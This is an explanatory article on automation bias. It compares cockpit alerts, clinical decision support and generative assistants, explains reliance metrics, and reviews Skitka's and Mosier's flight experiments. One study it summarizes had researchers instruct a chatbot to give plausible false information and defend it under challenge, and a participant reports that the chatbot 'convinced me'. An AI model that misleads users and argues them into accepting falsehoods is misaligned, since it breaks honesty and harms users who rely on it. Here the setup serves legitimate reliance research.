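# Automation bias with generative assistants and with earlier decision-support tools

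## What is automation bias, and which tools are compared here?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. This saves time when the aid is right, but it leads the user into error when the aid is wrong. Psychologists began studying it in the 1990s, as computers took over cockpit jobs such as planning fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing faults. Researchers have since looked for it among doctors who use prescribing software, radiologists who read mammograms marked by a computer and, most recently, people who work with generative assistants. These assistants are built on a large language model (LLM) and answer open-ended requests with newly written text, code or plans.

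In *Automation Bias*, an experiment with pilots of computerized cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term for errors people make when they treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This definition includes the cause of the error, which is that the person used the cue as a mental shortcut instead of looking for information. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research by more than 100 experts, define automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Someone who never looks for other information has no contradictory information to discount, but the cockpit researchers' definition still covers that person.

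### Commission and omission errors

A simulated flight shows the two forms the error can take. In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button when a gauge needle entered a red zone. Half the participants also had an automated monitoring aid, which displayed messages in a corner of the screen to announce events and recommend responses. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and on another six it displayed a directive that the instruments contradicted.

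A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice despite available contrary evidence, such as pressing the reset button because a message recommends it when the needles are in the normal range. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not point it out, such as doing nothing when a needle enters the red zone and no message appears. On average, participants with the aid made 3.92 of six possible commission errors and missed 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not announce. Participants without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of those same six events.

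A participant can make a commission error either by following the aid without checking the gauge, or by checking the gauge, seeing that it conflicts with the aid, and following the aid anyway. Both lead to the same button press, so researchers cannot distinguish them from error counts alone.

People make the same error with chatbots. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined a defense lawyer, Stephen Aarons, $5,000 and held him in contempt over his brief in a murder appeal. According to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, Aarons had given OpenAI's ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, presuming that he would get "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist. He had the transcript but did not check the summary against it,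 so this was a commission error, like pressing the button against the gauge. Aarons also said that he had not understood how far such systems can "hallucinate", or invent facts. If so, his mistake was partly a false belief about the tool, and this one case cannot show how carefully he would have checked if he had understood it.

Omission errors are harder to identify with a chatbot than with a gauge alarm, because the alarm should announce only a short list of events, while nobody can list everything a summary might have included. For example, it would have been an omission error if the summary had left out a real witness who helped the defense and Aarons had never looked for one.

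### Complacency, trust and sensible reliance

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its reliability warrants, so that the user misses its failures or notices them late. It differs from automation bias, which concerns how people make decisions. A pilot who stops scanning the instruments because the autopilot has worked properly for hours is complacent, even if the flight passes without incident. A pilot who sees a false fire warning and shuts down a healthy engine without checking the temperature gauge shows automation bias, and may have been watching the panel closely. The concepts overlap in omission errors, and in one theory both result from how people divide their attention.

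The abstract of *Automation* states that the omission errors did not come from "a general tendency toward complacency", since people without the aid caught nearly all the same events. That comparison rules out plain inattentiveness, but the aided participants may still have become complacent in the narrower sense just given, since only people who have an aid can become less watchful because of it.

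Trust is an attitude rather than a behavior. When asked afterwards, Skitka's participants underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81 percent for announcing events and 82 percent for giving correct directives, when the true figure was 94 percent for each. Yet they had followed about two thirds of its wrong directives. Some had presumably noticed mistakes and lowered their estimates, but the mismatch is reason enough not to substitute a trust questionnaire for a record of what people did.

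Automation bias is hardest to distinguish from sensible reliance on an aid that is usually right. Someone who follows a reliable aid will sometimes follow it into an error without having reasoned badly. In Skitka's study, participants with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, and participants without it to 83.68, so the aid helped overall. But the aid was right on 88 events, so a participant who always obeyed it and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88. The group with the aid did barely better than that, although it also had infallible instruments and could in principle have reached 100 by using both sources. That shortfall might reflect a bias, but checking the instruments also took attention away from the joystick task, which ran without a break and needed most of the participant's attention.

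Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, separate two ways of judging whether someone relied on an aid appropriately. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepted correct advice or rejected incorrect advice. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person deferred whenever the aid could be expected to do better than the person alone. Fok and Weld prefer to grade the strategy, and they give persuasive examples. In one, a person is right 60 percent of the time and an aid is right 99.999 percent of the time. The person should defer when unsure, but on the rare occasion when the aid errs, deferring counts as inappropriate under the outcome-graded standard. In another, two loan applications have identical details and receive identical advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Grading by outcome makes the same decision appropriate in the first case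 and inappropriate in the second.

Even when reliance is judged by the person's strategy, deferring to the aid can be a mistake. This depends largely on what information the person could have used. Someone who knows only that the aid has a better track record than their own should always defer, and the pair can then never outperform the aid. Someone who can also examine the case itself may do better. Fok and Weld mention photographers who leave the camera's exposure on automatic but override it in snow, where they know it tends to fail. A photographer who knows this but leaves it on automatic in snow has relied on it badly by either standard.

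In experiments, researchers usually plant the wrong advice themselves, so they can mostly count only outcomes. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is following advice when it is better than one's own answer and keeping one's own answer otherwise. The rates of each depend on which cases go in the denominator. Because these terms describe outcomes, a single instance of overreliance is weak evidence of automation bias. The evidence is stronger when people repeatedly follow wrong advice despite having information they could use to check it.

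### Rejecting good advice

People also rely on tools too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that audit software using scanning tools, borrows older terms from human-factors research, calling overreliance "misuse" and neglect of an aid "disuse". False alarms often cause disuse. A related finding is called algorithm aversion. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that people stop using simple algorithmic tools after seeing even minor mistakes, and that they judge the tool more harshly than they would a human adviser.

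Anthis and colleagues studied how people react to errors by a generative tool. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. One, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The mean bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. It made no significant difference whether the tool failed on simple or complicated diagrams.

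Errors reduced use, but that alone doesn't show aversion, because a sensible person also pays less for a worse tool. If the success rates participants saw had carried over exactly, a try would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents on average in the three groups. Participants in every group bid less than that, and the gap was largest for the best tool. This may reflect under-reliance, but there are other possible explanations. Participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their skill at it, and cautious people bid low on any gamble.

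Attempts to reduce automation bias can increase under-reliance, because a measure that makes people reject more advice will also make them reject some good advice.

### The tools from the user's side

The earlier decision-support tools compared here are cockpit aids, clinical decision support and image-reading software. Each gives a fixed kind of alert, mark, score or recommendation on a defined task. A cockpit alert is a light, sound or short message triggered when the system detects a particular condition, sometimes with a recommended action. The pilot did not ask for it and has to respond while flying the aircraft. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, interpretations or recommendations about a particular patient. One example is a prescribing alert, a box that appears when a doctor orders a drug and warns that it interacts with another drug on the patient's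 list. The doctor can change the order or override the warning, often by choosing a reason from a menu.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious regions on a medical image for a human reader. In mammography, the radiologist typically reads the images unaided, then switches on the marks and looks again at the marked regions. The radiologist still decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The absence of a mark can also influence that decision if the radiologist takes it as reassurance.

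With a chatbot, the user writes a question or pastes in a document and gets an answer in sentences. The user can then ask for more detail, object, or request sources. An agent is a generative assistant that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by opening files, searching the web, and writing and running code. The user sets a goal, and the agent makes most of the choices while the user is elsewhere. The user comes back to finished work, such as a report or changes to a program, usually with a short account of how the agent produced it.

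### Five features on which the tools differ

The table shows the typical case for each tool. Exceptions are easy to find. For example, a hospital might build an LLM into its records system so that suggestions appear without anyone asking for them.

| Tool | Form of output | Range of tasks | Who starts the consultation | Independent source to check against | Work of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
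| Cockpit alert | Light, sound or short message | A set list of events | The system | Other instruments | A glance, often under time pressure |
| Prescribing alert | Short warning about one order | Drug orders | The system, once the doctor enters an order | Patient's record, drug references | Seconds to minutes |
| CAD mark | Mark on a region of an image | One kind of search in one kind of image | The reader or the reading routine | The image at once; further tests only later | A second look by an expert |
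| Chatbot's answer | Newly written text | Almost any question | The user | Varies from a document in hand to nothing | From seconds to longer than the task itself |
| Agent's finished work | Document, program or plan | Many kinds of computer work | The user, who sets the goal | Source files, data and tests, some of them the agent's own work | Often long; can approach redoing the task |

Each of these features could plausibly increase or reduce automation bias, and only experiments can show which, so the features alone don't prove that one tool produces more of it than another. Anthis and colleagues point out that much of the evidence on reliance comes from conventional tools that gave binary or multiple-choice advice. They consider it unclear how far that evidence extends to open-ended requests, repeated work with agents, and large documents or codebases.

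A pilot can accept or reject an alert as a whole, but a chatbot's answer may be right in nine sentences and wrong in the tenth. Fluent prose might make the wrong sentence more convincing, or the surrounding detail might help the reader notice the error.

When an aid handles only a narrow range of tasks, users have a chance to learn how often it fails and on what. Generative assistants fail on some tasks that people find easy and succeed on others that people find hard, a pattern researchers call a jagged frontier, so a run of good answers on one task is a poor guide to the next. Users also have to put their requests into words, and Anthis and colleagues note that this leaves it uncertain whether a bad answer is the fault of the tool or the user.

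When consulting a tool is optional, its errors can reach only the people who consult it, whereas every pilot in the cockpit experiment is shown the false message. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. The researchers had planted errors in the suggestions that one group would see. Only about 70 percent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so an average over all participants reflects both whether they consulted it and whether they followed its suggestions. People who consult it may also be the ones who already doubt their own answer, and for them deferring is more reasonable.

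Skitka's experiment deliberately gave participants an independent source, a set of gauges that were never wrong. People rarely have such a reliable source in ordinary work. The transcript in the New Mexico case was itself computer-generated, and an agent's tests are a weak check on its program if the agent wrote both. Some questions can't be checked at all when the decision is made. A standard example in research on AI advice is whether a defendant will reoffend.

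When a source exists, the work of checking it can still differ greatly between tasks that look alike. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze. Without help, a person has to search the maze to find out whether it has a way through. If the aid answers yes and draws a route, the person can confirm the answer by tracing the line. If the line runs through a wall, the person knows the explanation is wrong but not whether another route exists. Highlighted text varies in a similar way. A highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm, but highlighted praise at the start of a film review doesn't show that the review is favorable, because the critic may turn against the film later.

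Bengio and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants labeled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they held more favorable attitudes toward AI. Finding an error is separate from the work of correcting it, and with an agent's report it may take much longer.

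## How is automation bias measured?

To show that an aid led someone into an error, a researcher needs evidence of what the person would have done without it. Counting the errors people make with an aid isn't enough, because they also make mistakes without one. Study designs differ in how they get this evidence, and some make automation bias look larger or smaller than it is.

### The main study designs

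One way to measure automation bias is to plant errors in an aid's output and compare people who use the aid with people who do the same task without it. In Skitka's simulated flight, participants with the aid missed, on average, about two more of the six events it failed to announce than participants without it. This design is good at catching omission errors because participants are free to neglect the gauges, as they might be at work. But the result is a group average, so it can't show whether a particular person would have caught a particular event without the aid.

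Researchers can also ask each person for an answer, show the advice and then ask again. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system and have long used it to study how people take advice from each other. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used it with 302 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The AI's advice was wrong on half of the 24 reviews. People judge only about 55 percent of such reviews correctly by themselves, so the participants had little knowledge of their own to set against the advice. If someone first answers "genuine", sees the advice "deceptive" and changes the answer, the advice is very probably the reason. But von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, point out that when the first answer and the advice agree, researchers cannot tell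 whether the person relied on the advice.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice can hide automation bias, because they then can't easily skip looking for evidence. In a long session, their first answers may also stop being independent of the AI. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after seeing a computer's advice. During the study, the researchers realized that advice on earlier patients could influence people's first answers on later ones, so they also analyzed how first answers changed over the session.

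Researchers can also show the advice from the start, which is closer to how many people use a chatbot, but then they see only the person's final answer. If that answer matches the wrong advice, the person may have followed the advice or made the same mistake independently, and without a comparison group both count as overreliance. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, add that paid online participants have little reason to engage with a question when the answer is already on the screen, which "can lead to artificially high over-reliance rates". This is a fair concern, but hurried employees may not engage much either, so the higher rate could be more realistic for some jobs.

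### The formulas and a worked example

Suppose people answer 200 yes-or-no questions, see a computer's advice on each one and answer again.

- In 120 cases the first answer and the advice are both right, and in 20 cases both are wrong. Nobody changes an answer in these 140 cases.
- In 40 cases the person is first wrong and gets right advice. In 30 of them the person switches.
- In 20 cases the person is first right and gets wrong advice. In 8 of them the person switches.

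Before the advice, 140 of the 200 answers are right. Afterwards 162 are, so accuracy rises by 11 points, from 70 to 81 percent.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 178 ÷ 200 = 89% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the advice ÷ decisions where the first answer and the advice differ | 38 ÷ 60 = 63% |
| Negative consultation rate | Right first answers that become wrong after the advice ÷ all decisions | 8 ÷ 200 = 4% |
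| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches from wrong to right ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice | 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first answers kept ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60 |

The agreement rate of 89 percent overstates reliance because in 140 of the 178 cases of agreement, people had given the same answer before they saw any advice. The switch fraction excludes those cases but doesn't distinguish good switches from bad ones. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues, 2023) introduced two measures that do, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). The best value for each is 1, but they need to be read together, because someone who always follows the advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never follows it has the reverse.

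Bo and colleagues also divide the share of right advice that people followed by the share of wrong advice that they followed. Here the ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.40, or about 1.9. A ratio of 1 would mean that people were as likely to follow wrong advice as right advice.

A person can go wrong by following advice too often or too rarely, or by failing to tell good advice from bad. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance does not separate these errors. They propose measuring the loss from each one against what a rational person could achieve on the same task. In the example, the advice is right in 40 of the 60 disagreements, so someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad should always switch, which would give 80 percent accuracy overall. The people in the example switched in 38 disagreements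 and were right in 42 of the 60. Switching in 38 at random would have made them right in about 33, so they have some ability to tell good advice from bad. Even so, their overall accuracy is only one percentage point higher than the computer's alone, while perfect judgment would have raised it to 90 percent.

When answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far a person moves toward the advice:

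Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who guesses that a jar holds 400 beans, is told 600 and settles on 500 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Keeping the first answer gives 0 and adopting the advice gives 1. The measure can produce extreme values when the first answer is close to the advice. Bo and colleagues give the example of someone who moves from 600 to 4,480 after being told 544, which gives −69.3. They dropped such outliers.

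A researcher who reports how often people relied on the advice also has to choose how large a move counts as reliance. In Bo and colleagues' bean-counting task, the reliance rate for the same set of trials was 79.7 percent if the move had to exceed 0.01, 60.7 percent if it had to exceed 0.5, and 32.7 percent if it had to exceed 0.99.

Their other task used law-school admission questions with five options, so a person's first answer and the advice could be different and both wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' RSR excludes such cases because it covers only right first answers. Bo and colleagues include them, and count keeping a wrong answer as correct self-reliance if the advice would not have improved it. They reason that a person who does so at least stays engaged and may learn something.

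Suppose a set of questions with more options produced the same 20 cases of right first answers and wrong advice, plus 30 cases in which both were wrong but different. If people kept their first answer in 15 of those 30, Schemmer and colleagues' RSR would still be 12 ÷ 20, or 0.60, while Bo and colleagues' would be 27 ÷ 50, or 0.54. The added cases probably affect the result considerably in the law-school task, where first answers were right only 36 percent of the time. On yes-or-no questions the two definitions give the same result, since two wrong answers are always identical.

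### Which measures studies use

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, selected from 729 search results. Sixteen of the experiments reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance (RAIR), 9 used relative self-reliance (RSR), 8 used the agreement rate, 8 used the switch fraction and only one used the weight of advice. In 20 experiments, participants gave an answer before seeing the advice, while 4 included a version that showed it from the start.

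These counts probably overstate how often researchers measure appropriate reliance, because Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching. They also searched mainly for computing research, and 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants, so the review provides little evidence about practice in aviation or radiology.

Even within this small group, researchers use terms differently. Ten experiments count any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, whatever the person thought at first. Another ten compare the person's first and final answers, following Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two use a scheme based on how far the technology dominates the user, which classes a switch from a wrong answer to a right one as "beneficial over-reliance". Schemmer and colleagues would call the same switch correct reliance on AI.

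Raees and Papangelis define overreliance in two ways. In their main text, it means accepting wrong advice. In the example, people end up agreeing with wrong advice in 28 of the 40 cases where they get it, or 70 percent. The formula in their appendix instead divides the number of right answers that people changed to wrong ones by the number of cases where they initially disagreed with the advice, which gives 8 ÷ 60, or 13 percent. The appendix also swaps the numerator and denominator in the formula for weight of advice, which would make it impossible to calculate for anyone who kept their first answer.

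### Why published rates cannot be lined up

The 8 errors that the advice caused are 4 percent of all decisions, but 40 percent of the 20 cases in which the advice could have turned a right answer into a wrong one. Two papers could therefore report 4 percent and 40 percent for the same behavior. The advice helped overall, but neither figure shows this.

The 70 percent figure should be compared with the error rate without advice. People had already given the wrong answer in 20 of the 40 cases with wrong advice, so an unaided group would presumably err in about 50 percent of them. A study that showed the advice from the start and included an unaided group would put the effect of the wrong advice at 20 percentage points. Without that group, a reader might attribute all 70 points to the advice.

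Results also depend on how often the aid is wrong. Suppose the advice is right in only half of the 200 cases, while people's first answers are as accurate as before. There are still 40 cases with a wrong first answer and right advice, but now 80 with a right first answer and wrong advice. If people switch at the same rates, they correct 30 wrong answers and abandon 32 right ones. RAIR and RSR stay at 0.75 and 0.60, but the negative consultation rate rises from 4 to 16 percent, and accuracy falls by one percentage point instead of rising by 11.

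Experimenters often choose high error rates to get enough failures to study. Haduong and Smith made half the advice wrong, as did Bo and colleagues in their law-school task. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave wrong advice on two of every six logic questions. A negative consultation rate from any of these experiments would overestimate the rate for a tool that errs once in fifty cases, unless people checked that tool much less.

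Participants' skill also affects the results, sometimes misleadingly. In the original example, with 40 pieces of wrong advice, suppose that experts are initially right in 30 of those cases instead of 20. If they also give in 40 percent of the time, they change 12 right answers to wrong ones instead of 8. Because they had more right answers to lose, their negative consultation rate is 6 percent, against 4 percent for the less skilled group, even though they finish with fewer wrong answers.

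RAIR and RSR reduce the effect of these differences but don't remove it. People who often see bad advice may learn to follow it less, and harder questions may make them quicker to accept it. Small question sets are another difficulty. In He and colleagues' study, a set of six questions included two pieces of wrong advice, so a participant's RSR for that set could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A participant who first got both of those questions wrong had no RSR for the set.

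### Clicks, time and checking

Records of on-screen behavior can help show whether someone failed to check the advice or checked it and accepted it anyway. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses of 77 participants who worked with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give plausible false information and to stand by it when challenged.

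Liu and colleagues gave participants 15 minutes for each of three tasks: ranking 15 items by their importance for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarizing a 700-word science article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. For the ranking, they measured overreliance by how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it. They planted 11 errors for the article task and 20 for the trip task, and measured the share that ended up in the participant's own work.

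They then cut the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar stretches. Five patterns went with high or low overreliance:

- **Copying.** In trip planning, people with high overreliance typically copied and pasted five or six times in a minute, often whole paragraphs. People with low overreliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
- **Reading the task.** People with low overreliance were more likely to read the task through before turning to the chatbot.
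- **Going back to the chatbot.** In the ranking task, people with high overreliance returned to the chatbot's answer for each item. People with low overreliance read it once and then did the ranking themselves.
- **Editing.** In the article task, high overreliance went with moving large blocks of text, and low overreliance with small changes to particular words.
- **Hesitating.** Nine people with high overreliance paused for a long time during the ranking task and then typed questions to the chatbot.

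The hesitation pattern is a reason to be cautious about counting follow-up questions as checking. These participants seem to have doubted the answer, but they raised their doubts with the same chatbot that had given it. One reported discussing the disagreement with it until "it convinced me".

These are correlations, and Liu and colleagues name other possible causes. A 15-minute limit encourages copying even in someone who distrusts the chatbot, and a person new to a subject may read carefully and still miss the error. Of the 54 recurring patterns that passed the researchers' reliability checks, 36 showed no significant link to overreliance. The researchers also labeled every stretch of a participant's log with that person's score for the whole task, so the analysis can't connect a particular act of copying to a particular error. The scores can also understate overreliance in people who check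 very little but write very short itineraries, which have room for few of the 20 planted errors.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, suggest tracking whether people click on an assistant's sources. This helps distinguish checking from blind acceptance, but only roughly, because people can open a source without reading it or leave it unopened when they already know the answer.

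### Open-ended text and code

The formulas for switching require a first answer from the person, advice that is either right or wrong, and a final answer that either matches the advice or doesn't. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a report usually has no first draft to compare with the result. The report may be mostly right, and the user may keep its structure, reject one of its claims and reword the rest.

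Reliance on a chatbot can be hard to score even when the user is choosing between two options. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a chatbot that argues for both options, or recommends one with reservations. If the user accepts its argument but not its recommendation, it is unclear whether the user relied on it. Early replies in a long conversation can also shape the user's later questions, so researchers cannot simply compare the user's view before and after a single piece of advice.

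Code raises similar problems. A program can run as intended and still contain a security hole, so accepting it may be partly right and partly wrong. Two correct programs may share almost no lines, and a programmer may accept a suggestion and then rewrite it a minute later. The share of suggestions that programmers accept is easy to record, but it may mainly reflect how useful the tool is. Liu and colleagues cite research at GitHub in which this share predicted developers' sense of their own productivity better than other measures did.

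When a task has no answer key, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcome. A user who relied on the assistant and didn't reach their goal would count as overrelying. This makes it possible to study career advice or planning, though the researcher might have to wait weeks for the result. The objection Fok and Weld raised with their loan example also applies here, since a sensible decision can turn out badly.

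They also suggest measuring how much of the assistant's text remains in the user's, for instance by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, tried several measures of this kind. They had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and write two responses, one analytical and one creative. Each person saw an AI suggestion for one of the responses. The researchers compared every response with the suggestion for that task, whether or not the writer had seen it.

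That baseline was essential because any two texts about the same story resemble each other. On a measure of similarity in meaning, with a maximum of 1, people who had not seen the suggestion averaged 0.64 and people who had seen it averaged 0.68, a difference that could be due to chance. Vocabulary overlap, the share of all distinct words in the two texts that appeared in both, rose from 9.3 to 10.8 percent. Similarity in sentence structure and sentiment also rose.

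These effects are small, and Welzel and Vincent treat their tests as exploratory. The increase was clearest in the analytical task, where the suggestion was a complete answer, and weaker in the creative task, where it was an outline. Each kind of suggestion appeared in only one task, so the study can't show whether the difference came from the task or the kind of suggestion.

The suggestions contained no planted errors, so borrowing from them was not in itself a mistake. Welzel and Vincent call this borrowing "adoption" and reserve "overreliance" for cases where someone has shown it to be harmful. Similarity scores can also miss real overreliance. A writer who takes a false claim from a chatbot and completely rewords it will score low on vocabulary overlap, even though the claim is still false.

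## What did the cockpit experiments find?

### The false engine fire

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of computerized aircraft. According to the trade publication Aviation Today, the pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The crew alerting system, which shows engine readings and warnings, gave a false warning of an engine fire. Before the flights, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators would also show a real fire.

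Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. By their own standard, then, shutting it down was the less safe choice, even though ignoring a real fire could destroy the aircraft. But they stated this standard only after the flight, so it may describe how they thought they ought to act rather than what they had in mind at the time.

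When the pilots explained their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. Interviews are therefore weak evidence that a pilot checked the instruments. A pilot who recalls a confirming reading may have misread the gauge, or may never have looked at it and filled in the memory later.

The study had too few pilots to give a reliable rate for the profession. It also had no group flying without the alert, but that matters less than usual because pilots don't normally shut down healthy engines. In another experiment that Aviation Today describes, 75 percent of crews with equipment that automatically sensed the aircraft's condition shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of crews with paper checklists.

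Crews have also acted on a single cue in real flights. A safety alert from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes a crew who saw an engine ignition light come on during an approach and assumed the engine had failed. They broke off the landing, tried to climb away on one engine, lost control and crashed. The crew seem to have misread the light rather than obeyed a false message, so they failed to verify a cue, but this is not a clear case of following wrong advice.

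### Students with and without an aid

In Skitka's experiment with 80 students, the group with the aid did better overall despite the errors the aid caused. This group did better on some types of event and worse on others.

| Events | Average with the aid | Average without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 correct | 71.85 correct |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.56 noticed | 5.82 noticed |
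| 6 events with a wrong directive | 2.08 without a commission error | 6.01 (implied by the total) |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Participants with the aid therefore gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the rest. The figure of 6.01 is the unaided group's total minus the other two rows, and it is presumably just above the maximum because of rounding. It suggests that the unaided participants got full credit for the six events with a wrong directive, since they never saw the directives and so could not follow them. If so, the totals may slightly understate how much the aid helped.

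Skitka also counted any button press as noticing an unannounced event, whereas ordinary events required the correct press. This may explain why people without the aid noticed 97 percent of the six unannounced events but responded correctly to only 82 percent of the ordinary ones. The comparison between the groups is still fair because both were scored the same way.

Of the 39 participants in the aided group, 38 followed at least one of the six wrong directives, and 18 followed at least five.

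*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) is the journal version of the experiment, and its error rates agree with those in the NASA report. According to Aviation Today's summary of the article, participants missed 41 percent of unannounced events with the aid and 3 percent without it, and they followed 65 percent of wrong directives. The NASA report's discussion wrongly gives the aided group's accuracy on unannounced events as 65 percent. The group missed an average of 2.44 events out of six, so its accuracy was 59 percent. The 65 is probably the commission error rate, put there by mistake.

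The two versions differ more in emphasis. In the journal abstract, Skitka and colleagues write that participants without automation "out-performed" those with it. This is true of the 12 events on which the aid failed, but not of the overall scores in the NASA report. Anyone deciding whether to install such an aid would also need the overall scores and some idea of how serious each kind of error is.

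Participants tended to make more omission and commission errors if they agreed that the aid helped them respond accurately, or that it let them "off-load" responsibility for the gauges and the map. The correlations were 0.44 for omission errors and about 0.6 for commission errors. Skitka and colleagues compare this to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone, with the computer as a member of the group. They also suggest that people choose whatever takes the least mental effort and treat the computer as an authority. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Participants answered the questions after the flights, so relying on the aid may have caused their beliefs rather than the reverse. In another experiment, adding a human crew member did not reduce either kind of error, which is at least consistent with loafing.

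The NASA report may misstate one of its results. In the text, Skitka writes that participants who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and calls the overall picture somewhat contradictory. But the accompanying table shows negative correlations between errors and the share of events on which participants thought the aid had failed. If the table's labels are right, participants who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors with it, as one would expect.

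### Not looking, or looking and discounting

It matters for design whether the students who obeyed wrong directives had looked at the gauges, because making a gauge more prominent would help someone who hadn't looked but might not help someone who had seen it and believed the aid instead. Skitka tried to separate the two explanations with written scenarios in which participants could not avoid seeing both sources.

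In one scenario, 70 students imagined flying a plane with two engines, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the story. The versions covered every combination of the computer's accuracy (50, 80 or 90 percent), the gauges' accuracy (the same three levels) and the distance to the nearest airport (close or far).

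Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. Because the versions were balanced, people with no preference would average 0. The average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, the great majority chose it.

Individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, which Skitka took as a sign that some people systematically prefer gauges and others prefer computers. The clusters could also consist of people who always followed the more reliable source and differed only in how they broke ties. The two sources were equally reliable in six of the 18 versions. Such a person who sided with the computer in all six ties would follow the computer 12 times and the gauges 6 times, for a score of +0.33. One who sided with the gauges in all six would score −0.33.

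Skitka repeated the test with stories about a possibly overheating car (69 students) and a possibly overheating nuclear reactor (61 students). The averages were again close to zero, at −0.01 and 0.04. But in these stories one source indicated that action was needed while the other indicated that nothing was wrong, and students tended to favor the first. Converted to percentages, the reactor scores mean that students followed the computer in 68 percent of choices when it recommended a shutdown, and the gauges in 69 percent when they indicated one. In the car story, students favored stopping when the neighborhood was safe but showed no clear preference when it was dangerous.

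Commission errors may also come from what Skitka calls an action bias, a preference for doing something over doing nothing. In the flight simulation, the aid always recommended an action, while the gauges usually indicated that participants should do nothing or something else. Some participants may have followed the aid because they preferred to act, whatever the source of the advice. This preference can be reasonable. An unnecessary reactor shutdown cuts off electricity for hours, but leaving an overheating reactor running could release radioactivity, so a careful person might shut it down even if the warning came from the less reliable source.

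Skitka concludes from the three scenarios that people don't discount the gauges once they have seen them, and that commission errors in the simulator came from not looking. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the scenarios removed the joystick and the competing tasks, and told people exactly how reliable each source was. Someone who can compare two percentages on paper may still give too little weight to a gauge glimpsed during a flight. People can also look at a gauge without taking in what it shows, which is a third possible cause of the errors. Recording eye movements in the simulator would have shown who looked at the gauges, but not whether they took in the readings.

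The pilots falsely remembered that the other indicators had confirmed the alert, which is some further evidence that they did not deliberately discount those indicators. A pilot who had consciously overruled them would probably have remembered that they disagreed with the alert.

### How monitoring lapses

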